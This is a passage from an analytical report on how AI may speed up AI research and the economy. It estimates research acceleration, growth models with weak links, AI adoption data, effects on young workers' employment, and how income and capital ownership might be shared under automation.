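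METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's staff surveys in its review of the company's February risk report. It objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Part of the difficulty is that speed and value differ, and another survey by METR (2026) asked about them separately. An engineer who produces 12 charts in the time that one used to take has worked 12 times as fast, but if her team needed just two of them, the value of her work has only doubled.

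Records of what people produced don't rely on self-assessment, but someone still has to judge what the output is worth. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If a line of code is worth as much as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output under every economic model Kwa considers. In one common type, output rises by a factor of 8^*s*, where *s* is the share of research effort spent on coding. The factor is 2 if *s* is a third and 2.8 if it is a half.

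Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. The weak point seems to be the assumed value of a line of code. If agents need twice as many lines as people for the same task, the useful increase in code is fourfold, and with *s* at a third, output rises by a factor of only 1.6. Even a correct figure for researchers' output would overstate the effect on AI progress, which also depends on chips.

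### How much of the research AI leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which measures the share of the company's research that Claude leads, rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

If these shares represent the time people would have needed for the work, Claude doing its 26% instantly would make research only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). A doubling would therefore require AI to speed up much of the work that people still lead. This fits Anthropic's statement to METR that AI accelerates its research mainly by assisting people and less through fully autonomous contributions. METR also saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

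The index's growth is more striking than its level. In a comment quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Todd extrapolates from it that Claude will be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a model may not be a good judge of who led a piece of work. The extrapolation also assumes that the remaining work is about as easy to hand over as the first quarter of the work was, but researchers have good reason to delegate the easiest work first. If choosing research directions takes up only 5% of the time, the index could reach 95% while people still made the most important decisions.

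On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The word "intern" is somewhat generous, because a human intern learns over months and may eventually propose a project, and OpenAI's definition requires neither. People still set the company's research priorities, and its agents often fail on much shorter tasks, according to its own success rates. OpenAI's next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would require more independence.

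Both companies describe a system that contributes a great deal to research directed by people. McCandlish similarly summarizes METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that development could, by default, accelerate further.

### Chips, training runs and judgement

If AI takes over more of the work, chips for experiments may become the main bottleneck. Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 experiments a month. Replacing its 500 researchers with 500,000 AI researchers would produce many more proposals, but the company could still test only 1,000 a month.

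This could also change the estimate of *r*. Forethought measures research effort by the number of human researchers, who got more chips for their experiments every year. Some of the progress credited to the researchers may therefore have come from the chips. Suppose that doubling the researchers alone is worth half as much as doubling both researchers and experiments. A measured *r* of 1.5 then falls to 0.75 if the number of experiments stays fixed, and progress slows down instead of speeding up.

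Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a new method halves that amount, the same chips can run 2,000 experiments a month. If the number of experiments always rose in proportion to software efficiency, *r* would remain at 1.5. The true value would probably lie between the two figures, because some experiments are hard to shrink. A technique that works on a small model can fail on a large one, and the only sure way to find out is to train a large one.

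Training time limits progress even when chips are plentiful. Suppose each generation of models needs three months of research and then three months of training. Making research ten times as fast would shorten the cycle from six months to 3.3, which is 1.8 times as fast, and even instant research would only double the pace. Companies can also shorten the cycle by making training more efficient or by continuing to train an existing model. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one internal model in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. The training runs may have overlapped, but new models evidently don't have to arrive six months apart.

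METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view changed several times as it learned more. According to Zvi, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. A bottleneck could slow the acceleration without stopping progress, for instance if Anthropic stayed at twice its old pace all year and never reached three times that pace.

Better judgement about which experiments to run would relieve the shortage of chips. If one experiment in 20 leads to a useful improvement, 1,000 experiments produce 50 improvements. A system that chose experiments well enough for one in 10 to succeed would produce 100 on the same chips, which is as good as doubling the number of chips. Copies of a system with poor judgement would be much less useful, since they would use up the chips on uninformative experiments.

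Judgement is also the research skill for which evidence of AI ability is weakest, as the evaluation-design test by Kinniment and colleagues and the agents' two rejected machine-learning studies showed. The doubling at Anthropic is weak evidence of whether this is changing, because the index behind it consists mainly of tasks with checkable answers. Models could improve twice as fast at writing and debugging code while their choice of experiments improved at the old rate. Each new generation would then mostly speed up the work that AI already does quickly, and people would still have to choose the experiments.

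## Estimating the effect on economic growth

Anthropic could double the pace of its research without any visible effect on the economy, because AI research is a tiny part of economic output. To raise growth noticeably, AI has to do much of the other work too. Economists' estimates of the effect range from slightly faster growth over several decades to growth of more than 30% a year. Their models are similar, but they disagree mainly about how much the tasks that still need people would slow the rest, and whether any such tasks will remain.

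### What explosive growth means

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, call growth explosive when the world's yearly output, after inflation, is more than 30% above its highest earlier level. Comparing output with its earlier peak excludes recoveries, such as when an economy loses half its output in a disaster and regains it the next year. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth, a good rate for a rich country, and in 2.6 years at 30%. After 20 years, output is 1.8 times its starting level at 3% growth and 190 times at 30%.

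Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They caution against placing much confidence in that figure, because it relies on growth models under conditions in which nobody has been able to test them.

### Workers that money can buy

A country can invest part of its output in machines and research, but it can't buy more people. The main argument for explosive growth is that AI would remove this limit.

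Suppose a country doubles its machines and its research effort while its workforce stays the same. If machines have a weight of 0.3 in production and workers 0.7, doubling the machines multiplies output by 2^0.3, or 1.23. Research also raises output, but new ideas get harder to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that doubling research effort eventually multiplies productivity by only 2^0.32, or 1.25. Output therefore grows by a factor of only 1.54 when investment doubles, so growth slows unless the population increases.

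If AI systems do all the work, investment buys workers as well as machines. Doubling both doubles output, and the extra research brings the factor to 2.5. The country can then more than double its inputs in the next round, so growth accelerates. This is the same kind of feedback as in AI research, but it involves the whole economy. Scarce land and energy would weaken it. Growth would no longer accelerate if doubling workers and machines multiplied output by only 1.6, because research would then bring the factor to exactly two.

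Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument needs no new ideas at all, only cheap AI workers. In their calculation, growth exceeds 30% a year if the cost of an AI system that replaces one worker is below

$150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

where *s* is the share of output that the economy invests. If it invests a fifth, the limit is about $15,000. They estimate the actual cost at about $15,000 too, assuming that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second and that AI software is equally efficient. If the brain performs ten times as many, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. Falling hardware prices could make up that difference in about eight years, at the halving time of 2.5 years that they cite. But the estimate covers only computing, and a worker who lays pipes also needs a body.

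Epoch AI built a more detailed model, *GATE* (2025), which anyone can run online with their own assumptions. In the model, investors buy chips and pay for research into better chips and algorithms. The chips and algorithms determine what share of tasks AI can do. Automation raises output, and investors spend part of the increase on more chips. Building chips too quickly raises their cost, which slows this feedback loop.

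The model assumes that enough computing power eventually automates every task, so it is useful for working out what would follow from full automation but can't show whether it will happen. It also leaves out possible shortages of training data, which makes automation look faster, and any effect of AI on research in other fields, which makes growth look slower.

That second omission could be large. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the research effort of AI systems grows at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. If the two started out equal, total effort would be 13 times as large a year later. With the diminishing returns above, that increase would eventually multiply productivity by about 2.3. According to the essay, gains are likely to be smaller in fields that depend on slow experiments.

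### The slowest necessary step

The main argument against explosive growth is that the tasks AI does not do could limit total output. A restaurant with unlimited free food, for example, can still serve only as many dinners as its cooks can prepare. Economists call tasks that limit output in this way *weak links*. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI and concluded that bottlenecks could restrain growth unless AI automates the production of both goods and ideas.

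Charles Jones expects AI to improve quickly, and Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports that he calls it probably the most transformative technology of the modern era. But *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth will accelerate only when machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that limit overall output. Even if a computer solves equations instantly, for example, someone still has to decide which ones are worth solving.

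How much a weak link matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily people can use more of one thing in place of another. If butter becomes 1% more expensive relative to margarine and people buy 2% less butter relative to margarine, the elasticity is 2. For left and right shoes it is zero, because a second left shoe can't replace a right one.

When the elasticity is below 1, people spend a smaller share of their money on whatever becomes cheaper. Farming is the standard example. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, agriculture has shrunk from 90% of output to 0.8% since machines took over much of the work. Food is as necessary as ever, but making it cheaper would now add little to total output.

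Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what happens when some tasks become free and unlimited. If those tasks used to make up a share *s* of all costs, and the elasticity *σ* is below 1, then

new output / old output = (1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

If half of all tasks become free and the elasticity is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and output only doubles. At this elasticity, the formula gives the same result as Amdahl's law with an unlimited uplift.

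Jones and Tonetti apply their formula to work that AI might take over soon. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5. Work that people could do remotely on a computer makes up perhaps a third. Making all of it free would raise output by 50% at the same elasticity, and by 18% at their preferred value of 0.3.

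### What happens to the freed workers

These gains are small partly because the formula leaves the freed workers and machines idle. Erdil and Besiroglu instead move them to the remaining tasks. If half of the tasks become free, the other half then gets twice as many workers and machines, which doubles the gain. The table compares the two assumptions at an elasticity of 0.5.

| Share of tasks that become free | Growth in output if freed workers and machines stay idle | Growth in output if they move to the remaining tasks |
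|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 100% | No limit from this formula | No limit from this formula |

The true effect probably lies between the two columns and moves towards the right-hand one over time. A programmer can't rewire a house next week, but she could learn to in a few years. Some machines can't move to other work at all. For example, a server that used to run accounting software is no help to a nurse.

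Even a large gain in output counts as explosive growth only if it comes quickly. A tenfold rise has to take less than nine years to keep growth above 30% a year, and a hundredfold rise less than 18. The automated tasks also have to cost almost nothing. If AI did every task at a tenth of the old cost, output could rise at most tenfold.

The effect also depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At 0.3, automating 90% of tasks multiplies output by 2.7 if the freed workers stay idle and by 27 if they move to the remaining tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu think values below about a third, which would rule out massive gains, are probably too low to be plausible, because estimates for the American economy range from 0.45 to 0.87. But those estimates measure how easily machines replace workers overall. Firms also automate more tasks when wages rise, so the overall figure can be high even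 if tasks are poor substitutes for one another, which makes Jones and Tonetti's lower value quite plausible.

### When nothing is left for people to do

If machines do every task, including physical work, no weak link needs a person any more. Growth then depends on how quickly machines can produce more machines. The stock of machines grows each year by

(share of output invested) × (output per dollar of machines) − (share of machines that wear out)

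In Jones and Tonetti's figures, the economy invests 20% of its output, a dollar of machines and buildings produces 40 cents of output a year, and 5% of the stock wears out each year. The stock therefore grows by 3% a year, so full automation would not cause explosive growth if machines stayed as productive as they are now. But if each dollar of machines produced twice as much, the stock would grow by 11% a year, and after another doubling by 27%. Once production no longer needs people, every improvement in the machines permanently raises the growth rate.

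If 5% of tasks always need people, automating the rest raises output by a factor of 20 when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, or by a factor of 3.6 when it is 0.3, assuming that the freed workers stay idle. After that, growth falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti take to be about 0.5% a year. Their examples of such tasks include rewiring a renovated building and helping someone with dementia through a confused night.

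Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that Jones underestimates how general AI will be. Jones relies on a century of data in which machines took over roughly 2% of the remaining tasks each year. At that rate, automating half of the remaining tasks would take 34 years, and automating 90% would take 114. But earlier machines each did a narrow job, so engineers had to automate tasks one at a time. A robot that could learn any physical job would automate the work of electricians and carers at about the same time, and the elasticity would then no longer matter.

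This objection is strong if such robots arrive, but progress in software is little evidence that they will. Some tasks may also need people because customers want a person to do them, as in professional sport. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such preferences would stop explosive growth. They may be right about most goods, since few buyers care who made their washing machine, but this is less clear for care, teaching and companionship.

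Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces much of the disagreement to weak links. The argument may depend most on the share of tasks that people will still have to do in the end, and neither benchmarks nor past growth show whether that share is 5% or zero.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth year by year, with AI helping produce the ideas that lead to more automation. In the first scenario, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as they have across American business. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had not accelerated.

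In the second scenario, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Economic growth starts at 4.2%, exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the model, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people, but the model would stop being usable before then.

The historical data behind both scenarios are weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they themselves call heroic. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, yet growth never became explosive. This doesn't contradict the table above, because those machines were not free, but it shows that an economy can automate a great deal without growing unusually fast.

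### Why adoption may take decades

All these calculations treat a task as automated once a machine can do it more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a "normal technology", argue that automation will take longer because organisations, rules and trust change slowly. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but according to Inference Magazine, electricity did not overtake steam in the American economy until around 1920. Many factories had a single steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners gained most from electric motors after rearranging the whole building, which few wanted to do while the old setup still worked.

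AI requires a similar rearrangement of work, though no new wiring. A hospital that buys software to read X-rays must also decide who signs the report, who pays if it is wrong and what the radiologist does instead. According to the software company ServiceNow, 57% of the businesses most advanced in AI invest in training their staff, compared with 4% of the others (Kahn, 2026, *For big companies seeking ROI from AI, people matter more than models*). This is only weak evidence that habits are the obstacle, because ServiceNow sells AI products and successful businesses may have more money for training.

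Slow adoption can make a very large gain look ordinary. If AI eventually quadruples output, it adds about 15% a year to growth when the change takes ten years, but only 3.5% when it takes 40.

People who expect faster change can reply that it doesn't depend on old firms adapting. An AI-run firm would have no established practices to change, and it could enter a market and take customers from firms that don't adapt. If such firms began with 1% of a market and doubled their share every year, they would have 64% after six years.

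New firms have rarely moved that fast. Amazon also started without old habits, yet 30 years later all online shops together had only about a sixth of American retail sales. Amazon had to find managers and build warehouses. An AI-run firm could copy its managers, but it would still have to build the warehouses. AI-run firms could therefore enter translation or bookkeeping very quickly, because the product is digital, but an AI-run builder would still have to wait for planning permission. The reply also holds only if AI can run a firm well, which Andon Market and the other trials have not shown.

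### Adoption and profits in 2026

Surveys disagree widely about how many firms use AI, mostly because they ask different firms different questions.

| Survey | Share using AI | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, July 2026 | 22% | American firms with employees |
| US Census Bureau, October 2026 | 40.7% | American firms with at least 250 employees |
| Survey of executives, early 2026 | 69% | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries |
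| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | 86% | 2,473 small-business owners from its training programme |

The Census Bureau's figure is the best guide to how many American firms use AI, because its sample covers the whole economy. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that the figure had risen from 18% in eight months. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) gives October averages by firm size. All groups with fewer than 50 employees were between 21% and 24%, and since most firms are that small, the overall rate was probably about 23%. Large firms, which produce a large part of total output, had reached about 41%, up from roughly 30% in February.

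Later figures may be harder to compare. On 19 October, following an order by President Trump, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI. It had already widened the question in November 2025, from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function, so the sharp rise around that date is not real growth.

Adoption rates are also a poor measure of how much work AI does. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found only 15% of its small businesses had fully built AI into their main operations. In the survey of executives described in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), those who used AI regularly did so for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. The executives expected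 AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than 0.5% a year. But they answered before the strongest models of 2026 appeared.

*The state of AI in 2026*, published in August by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of companies that reported any effect on profit stayed at 37%. This fits the view that adopting AI takes time to raise profits. It is weaker evidence that AI produces nothing, because competition can force companies to pass the gains on to customers.

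### From more code to more output

Programming is the clearest example of a weak link so far, because AI has changed it most. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September. Downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it.

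With an elasticity of 0.5, these figures imply that coding makes up about 36% of the work behind a release. If coding then required no work, releases would rise by only 56% over their original level. The calculation is rough, since 180% is the highest of the estimates and some of the additional code may be worthless. AI could also start to do the testing and marketing. But 56% more releases would add little to the economy if people's time for new software is the next bottleneck, as the download figures suggest.

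American productivity has not surged. Output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, a rate at which it would double in 33 years. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives a higher annualised rate for the third quarter alone, but quarterly rates vary a lot, and the second quarter's was 2.1%. Productivity has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. AI may have contributed recently, but the faster growth began years before AI agents could do an hour's work.

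A modest effect of AI would be hard to detect in such figures. Jones and Tonetti cite two forecasts for the coming decade. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect about 0.7. The first effect would be too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations, and even the second might take several years to confirm. Inference Magazine forecasts that AI will soon add 3% to 9% a year to economic growth. An effect that large should be much easier to see, and there is no sign of it yet.

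Growth of about 2% is close to the starting rate in Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario and well below the 4.2% starting rate in their faster one. If growth is still near 2% in 2030, the faster scenario's forecast will have been wrong. That would not show whether explosive growth is possible later, because in the slower scenario an economy that will eventually automate everything grows at almost the same rate for the next 75 years as one that never automates the last 3% of tasks. A better early sign would be robots that take on unfamiliar physical jobs without months of engineering for each one, since those jobs are among the last that would still need people.

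## Working out who earns and who owns when systems do the work

Fast economic growth does not by itself determine who receives the extra income. Most people live mainly on what they earn from work. Even if AI systems do what their owners intend and nobody uses them to cause harm, these people would still need to know what their work will be worth and, if it is worth little, who owns the machines that replaced it.

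### Why a machine's cost limits pay

Suppose a translator earns $30 an hour, and a system becomes able to do an hour of her work with $10 of computing power. Her employer then has no reason to pay her more than $10 an hour. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, applies this rule to an economy in which machines can do every kind of work. In his model, pay stays above zero because computing power stays scarce. Each hour the translator works frees computing power for other uses, and she can earn as much as that computing power is worth. But economic growth no longer raises her pay, because firms meet new demand for translation by using more computers instead of competing for translators.

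Until machines can do everything, automation can raise pay or lower it. It makes the economy more productive, which increases demand for the tasks that only people can do. But people who lose their old tasks then compete for the remaining ones. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe a race between automation and the accumulation of machines. If machines can do a share *m* of all tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output in their model is proportional to

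1 / (*m*²/*K* + (1 − *m*)²/*L*)

where *K* is the stock of machines and *L* is the number of workers. The *labour share*, the part of national income that goes to pay, is the second term in the brackets divided by the sum of the two terms. The table starts from their initial values (*m* = 0.608, *K* = 4.6 and *L* = 1) and sets output and pay per worker at 100.

| Tasks that machines can do | Stock of machines | Output | Pay per worker | Labour share |
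|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | Initial | 100 | 100 | 66% |
| 82% | Initial | 131 | 36 | 18% |
| 82% | Doubled | 222 | 104 | 31% |
| 82% | Quadrupled | 339 | 243 | 47% |
| 100% | Quadrupled | 454 | 36 | 5% |

In the last row, people and machines can do all the same tasks, so output is proportional to *K* + *L*.

If automation spreads to 82% of tasks and nobody builds more machines, pay falls by almost two thirds even though output rises. If the stock of machines quadruples, pay more than doubles, because the extra machines raise demand for people to do the remaining 18% of tasks. Full automation ends this advantage, and pay drops to 36 however many machines there are.

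Korinek and Suh also simulate the race over time. When machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output and pay both grow by roughly 2% a year. When full automation takes 20 years, pay rises slightly and then collapses before the end. When it takes five years, pay collapses after about three. In another simulation, machines quickly take over many tasks but leave a long tail of difficult ones. Pay collapses and starts to recover around the ninth year, once the stock of machines has caught up, which would be too late for many workers who were 55 when pay fell.

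Restrepo concludes, more optimistically, that workers as a group earn more after the transition than before it. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so employers in the AI economy have to pay them at least that much. However, he starts from an economy with no computing power, in which human skill is the only scarce resource. Today's workers already earn more than they would in that economy because they have machines to work with, and a zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. Korinek and Suh's model has a different starting point but gives a similar result, since pay after full automation is exactly what it would be without machines. That is well below what people earn now. Better technology could make up the difference, but productivity would have to be 2.8 times as high to bring pay back to 100.

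### A smaller share of a larger total

Total pay can rise even when labour's share of output falls. If output grows from 100 to 1,000 while the labour share falls from 60% to 10%, total pay rises from 60 to 100. Workers as a group would earn less than before only if their share fell below 6%.

Restrepo expects the labour share to approach zero eventually, but by his figures this could take decades. In his model, the labour share can't exceed the share of total computing power that human brains provide. He puts the world's computers at 10^21 operations per second and a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have 80,000 times the computing power of all the computers. The limit would fall to 10% only after the computers' power had grown 720,000-fold, which would take about 35 years at the average pace since 2007. But the labour share could fall much sooner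 if software needs far less computing power for a job than a brain uses.

Total pay can also rise while most workers earn less. Suppose ten workers earn 6 each, for a total of 60. Later, two of them earn 35 each and the other eight earn 3.75 each, for a total of 100. Total pay has risen by two thirds, but eight of the ten workers have lost more than a third of their income. Korinek and Suh find a similar split when some people are harder to replace than others. A shrinking group of superstars earns more and more, while automation makes most other workers' skills much less valuable.

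How suddenly people lose income depends on what holds automation back. If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful and only the software is missing, each breakthrough can replace an occupation at once. A tax adviser might earn more than ever one year and a fraction of that the next, after software takes over the last part of her job.

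People may keep some jobs because automating them isn't worth the computing power. Restrepo suggests hospitality and live performance as examples, though pay in those jobs would stay below the cost of a machine. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as judge and priest. Korinek and Suh find that enough reserved jobs could keep pay growing even when machines can do everything.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

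*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that AI already affects work. It uses American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6%.

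Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, while employment held up where they use it to help with their own work. Base pay has hardly changed, but this does not necessarily contradict the wage models, because employers rarely cut salaries quickly and the records leave out bonuses and shares. The affected workers are also a small group, and the fall in their employment amounts to at most about 0.6% of the jobs in the sample.

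Other researchers doubt that AI is the main cause. The Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspects remote work. The Daily Upside reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, which makes it harder for managers to train beginners.

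Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A graduate who works in a café because she can't find a programming job lowers employment in an exposed occupation, but she doesn't count as unemployed. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment has risen for young people both with and without degrees. It treats this as evidence that AI is probably not to blame, since those without degrees are less likely to work in exposed jobs. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find the employment gap among occupations that employ few graduates.

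The size of the decline also depends on the starting date, because exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and some of the later fall was a return to normal. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, that return was complete by November 2022, and young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations has since fallen by another 17 or 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. The gap shrinks to about 15 points when they adjust for remote work, and to nine when they adjust for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. It is unclear which figure is better, because AI may be replacing the knowledge that people learn at college.

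The most serious weakness is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 points in the payroll sample but only two in the American Community Survey, and the survey's margin of error includes zero. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some jobs, but the 19% figure is a poor guide to the national effect.

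### Who owns the machines

If most income stops coming from work, it matters much more who owns what. Thomas Piketty claimed that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel think he was wrong about the past. Extra tools are of little use without more people to use them, so when owners accumulated more capital, its returns fell and pay rose. Once robots can use the tools, accumulating capital will no longer push returns down and pay up.

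The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75, above the highest that any country has recorded (0.63, in South Africa). But people don't hold the same mix. Poorer families mostly own homes, which contribute nothing to a robot factory, and 42% of Americans own no shares.

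Small differences in saving and returns then compound. Suppose one family earns 10% a year on its wealth and saves four fifths of that, while another earns 8% and saves half. Their wealth grows by 8% and 4% a year, so after 50 years the ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's is 6.6 times what it was at the start. Ordinary savers may also have no access to the best investments. Small investors can rarely buy into private firms, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% to 19% since 2000.

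Owners of computing power, models and land would probably gain at different times. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns while it is scarce, and ordinary returns once there is enough of it. The owner of a model earns a lot only while rivals have nothing as good, as the price war between simulated vending machines illustrated. Nobody can manufacture more land, so its owners could gain most in the end. But owners of land and other natural resources now receive only about 5% of world income, and Trammell and Patel think that share could stay low for a long time.

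Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise, perhaps to 70%, but thinks it would reach 100% only under very specific conditions. For capital to grow without limit, its return must always cover what savers demand for waiting, perhaps 4% a year, plus the value that machines lose. Rapid progress makes machines lose value faster because they become obsolete sooner. If a dollar of machines produces 40 cents a year, as in Jones and Tonetti's figures, people stop adding machines once the machines lose more than 36% of their value a year. An AI chip might lose value that fast, but a power station or a factory building would not.

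Albrecht also says that labour becomes worthless if machines are perfect substitutes for it, but in both wage models a fully replaceable worker still earns what the machine would cost. Although his main criticism is sound, it rules out only the most extreme outcome. If 70% of income went to capital, the quarter of Americans who have no wealth would share the other 30% with everyone else who works.

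Even so, people with modest savings could do very well in absolute terms. In Korinek and Suh's scenario with full automation after 20 years, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year. Savings of $10,000 growing at that rate would reach about $270,000 after another 20 years. Someone with no savings would still have nothing, so owning a little rather than nothing may matter more than being very rich rather than rich.

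### Countries that own little

For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they could make their many workers much more productive by importing equipment and methods. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to end this, because robot factories would not need those workers. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly proportional to the capital per person it started with. A country that started with a twentieth of America's capital per person would stay at about a twentieth of America's income per person, even if both countries became much richer.

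The limit on pay would probably affect rich countries first. A system that costs $5 an hour can replace a clerk in Ohio who earns $25, but it costs more than a clerk in Bangladesh who earns $2. As computing gets cheaper, the clerk in Bangladesh loses that advantage, and a country that depends on exporting low-cost services has little else to sell abroad.

Natural resources would help some countries. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil. But natural resources account for only about 5% of world income today. If that share stayed the same, the poorest countries would receive only about 5% of world income from natural resources even if they owned them all, which they don't. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

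### Spreading the income

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a worldwide tax on capital with higher rates for larger fortunes. A tax in one country would drive investment elsewhere, and automation would speed this up because robot factories don't need a local workforce. Suppose an investor has equal capital in two countries. If one raises its tax and she puts all new investment in the other, her capital there doubles in about a decade at a 5% return, or within a year at a 100% return.

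Albrecht objects that taxes on capital hurt workers, because they lead to fewer machines and therefore lower pay. The table from Korinek and Suh's model suggests that this is true during the transition to full automation but not afterward. With 82% of tasks automated, a tax that halved the stock of machines from four times its initial level to twice that level would cut pay from 243 to 104. Under full automation, pay is 36 in both cases, so workers would lose no pay and gain whatever the tax paid for. The tax would still slow growth, as Trammell and Patel acknowledge. Introducing it too early could do a lot of harm, but if a government waited too long, the capital might already have left.

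Taxes on inheritance or land avoid some of these problems. Trammell and Patel think people save less for their heirs than for themselves, so taxing large inheritances should reduce saving by less than taxing the living does. Owners can't avoid a land tax by moving the land abroad, but the tax can raise at most what the land earns.

A tax on computing power would also raise the limit on pay. If the translator's replacement costs $10 an hour, a 50% tax lets her earn up to $15. But customers pay more for translation, and the employer has a reason to rent computers in a country without the tax. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation can bring workers significant gains but causes a growing loss of output.

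A public fund could instead buy shares in companies and pay everyone a dividend, as Alaska has done since 1982 with a fund built on oil revenue. People would then own part of the growth without having to save for it. But the government would first have to find the money, and if it waited until AI companies were earning most of the income, their shares would be expensive. A fund that bought only publicly traded shares would also miss private firms. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out its returns.

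Cash payments reach people fastest and don't require them to manage investments. American output is roughly $90,000 per person, so a payment of $9,000 to everyone would take 10% of it. If output tripled, the same 10% would pay for $27,000 each. But the payments would give recipients no ownership, and a later government could cut them. Funding them would also require taxes, so governments would need a way to tax capital that can move elsewhere.

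OpenAI favours spreading access to the systems themselves. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, want to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI", meaning an AI with general human-level ability. This could be worth a great deal to people who now go without a doctor or a lawyer. A personal AGI would be a weaker source of income, because a service that everyone's system can provide will not sell for much more than the cost of the computing power it uses. The supply of computing power would also limit what each person's system could do. By Restrepo's figures, an equal share of the world's computers would give each person about 1/80,000 of the computing power of one brain, although not everyone would need their share at once and efficient software could do more with the same computing power.

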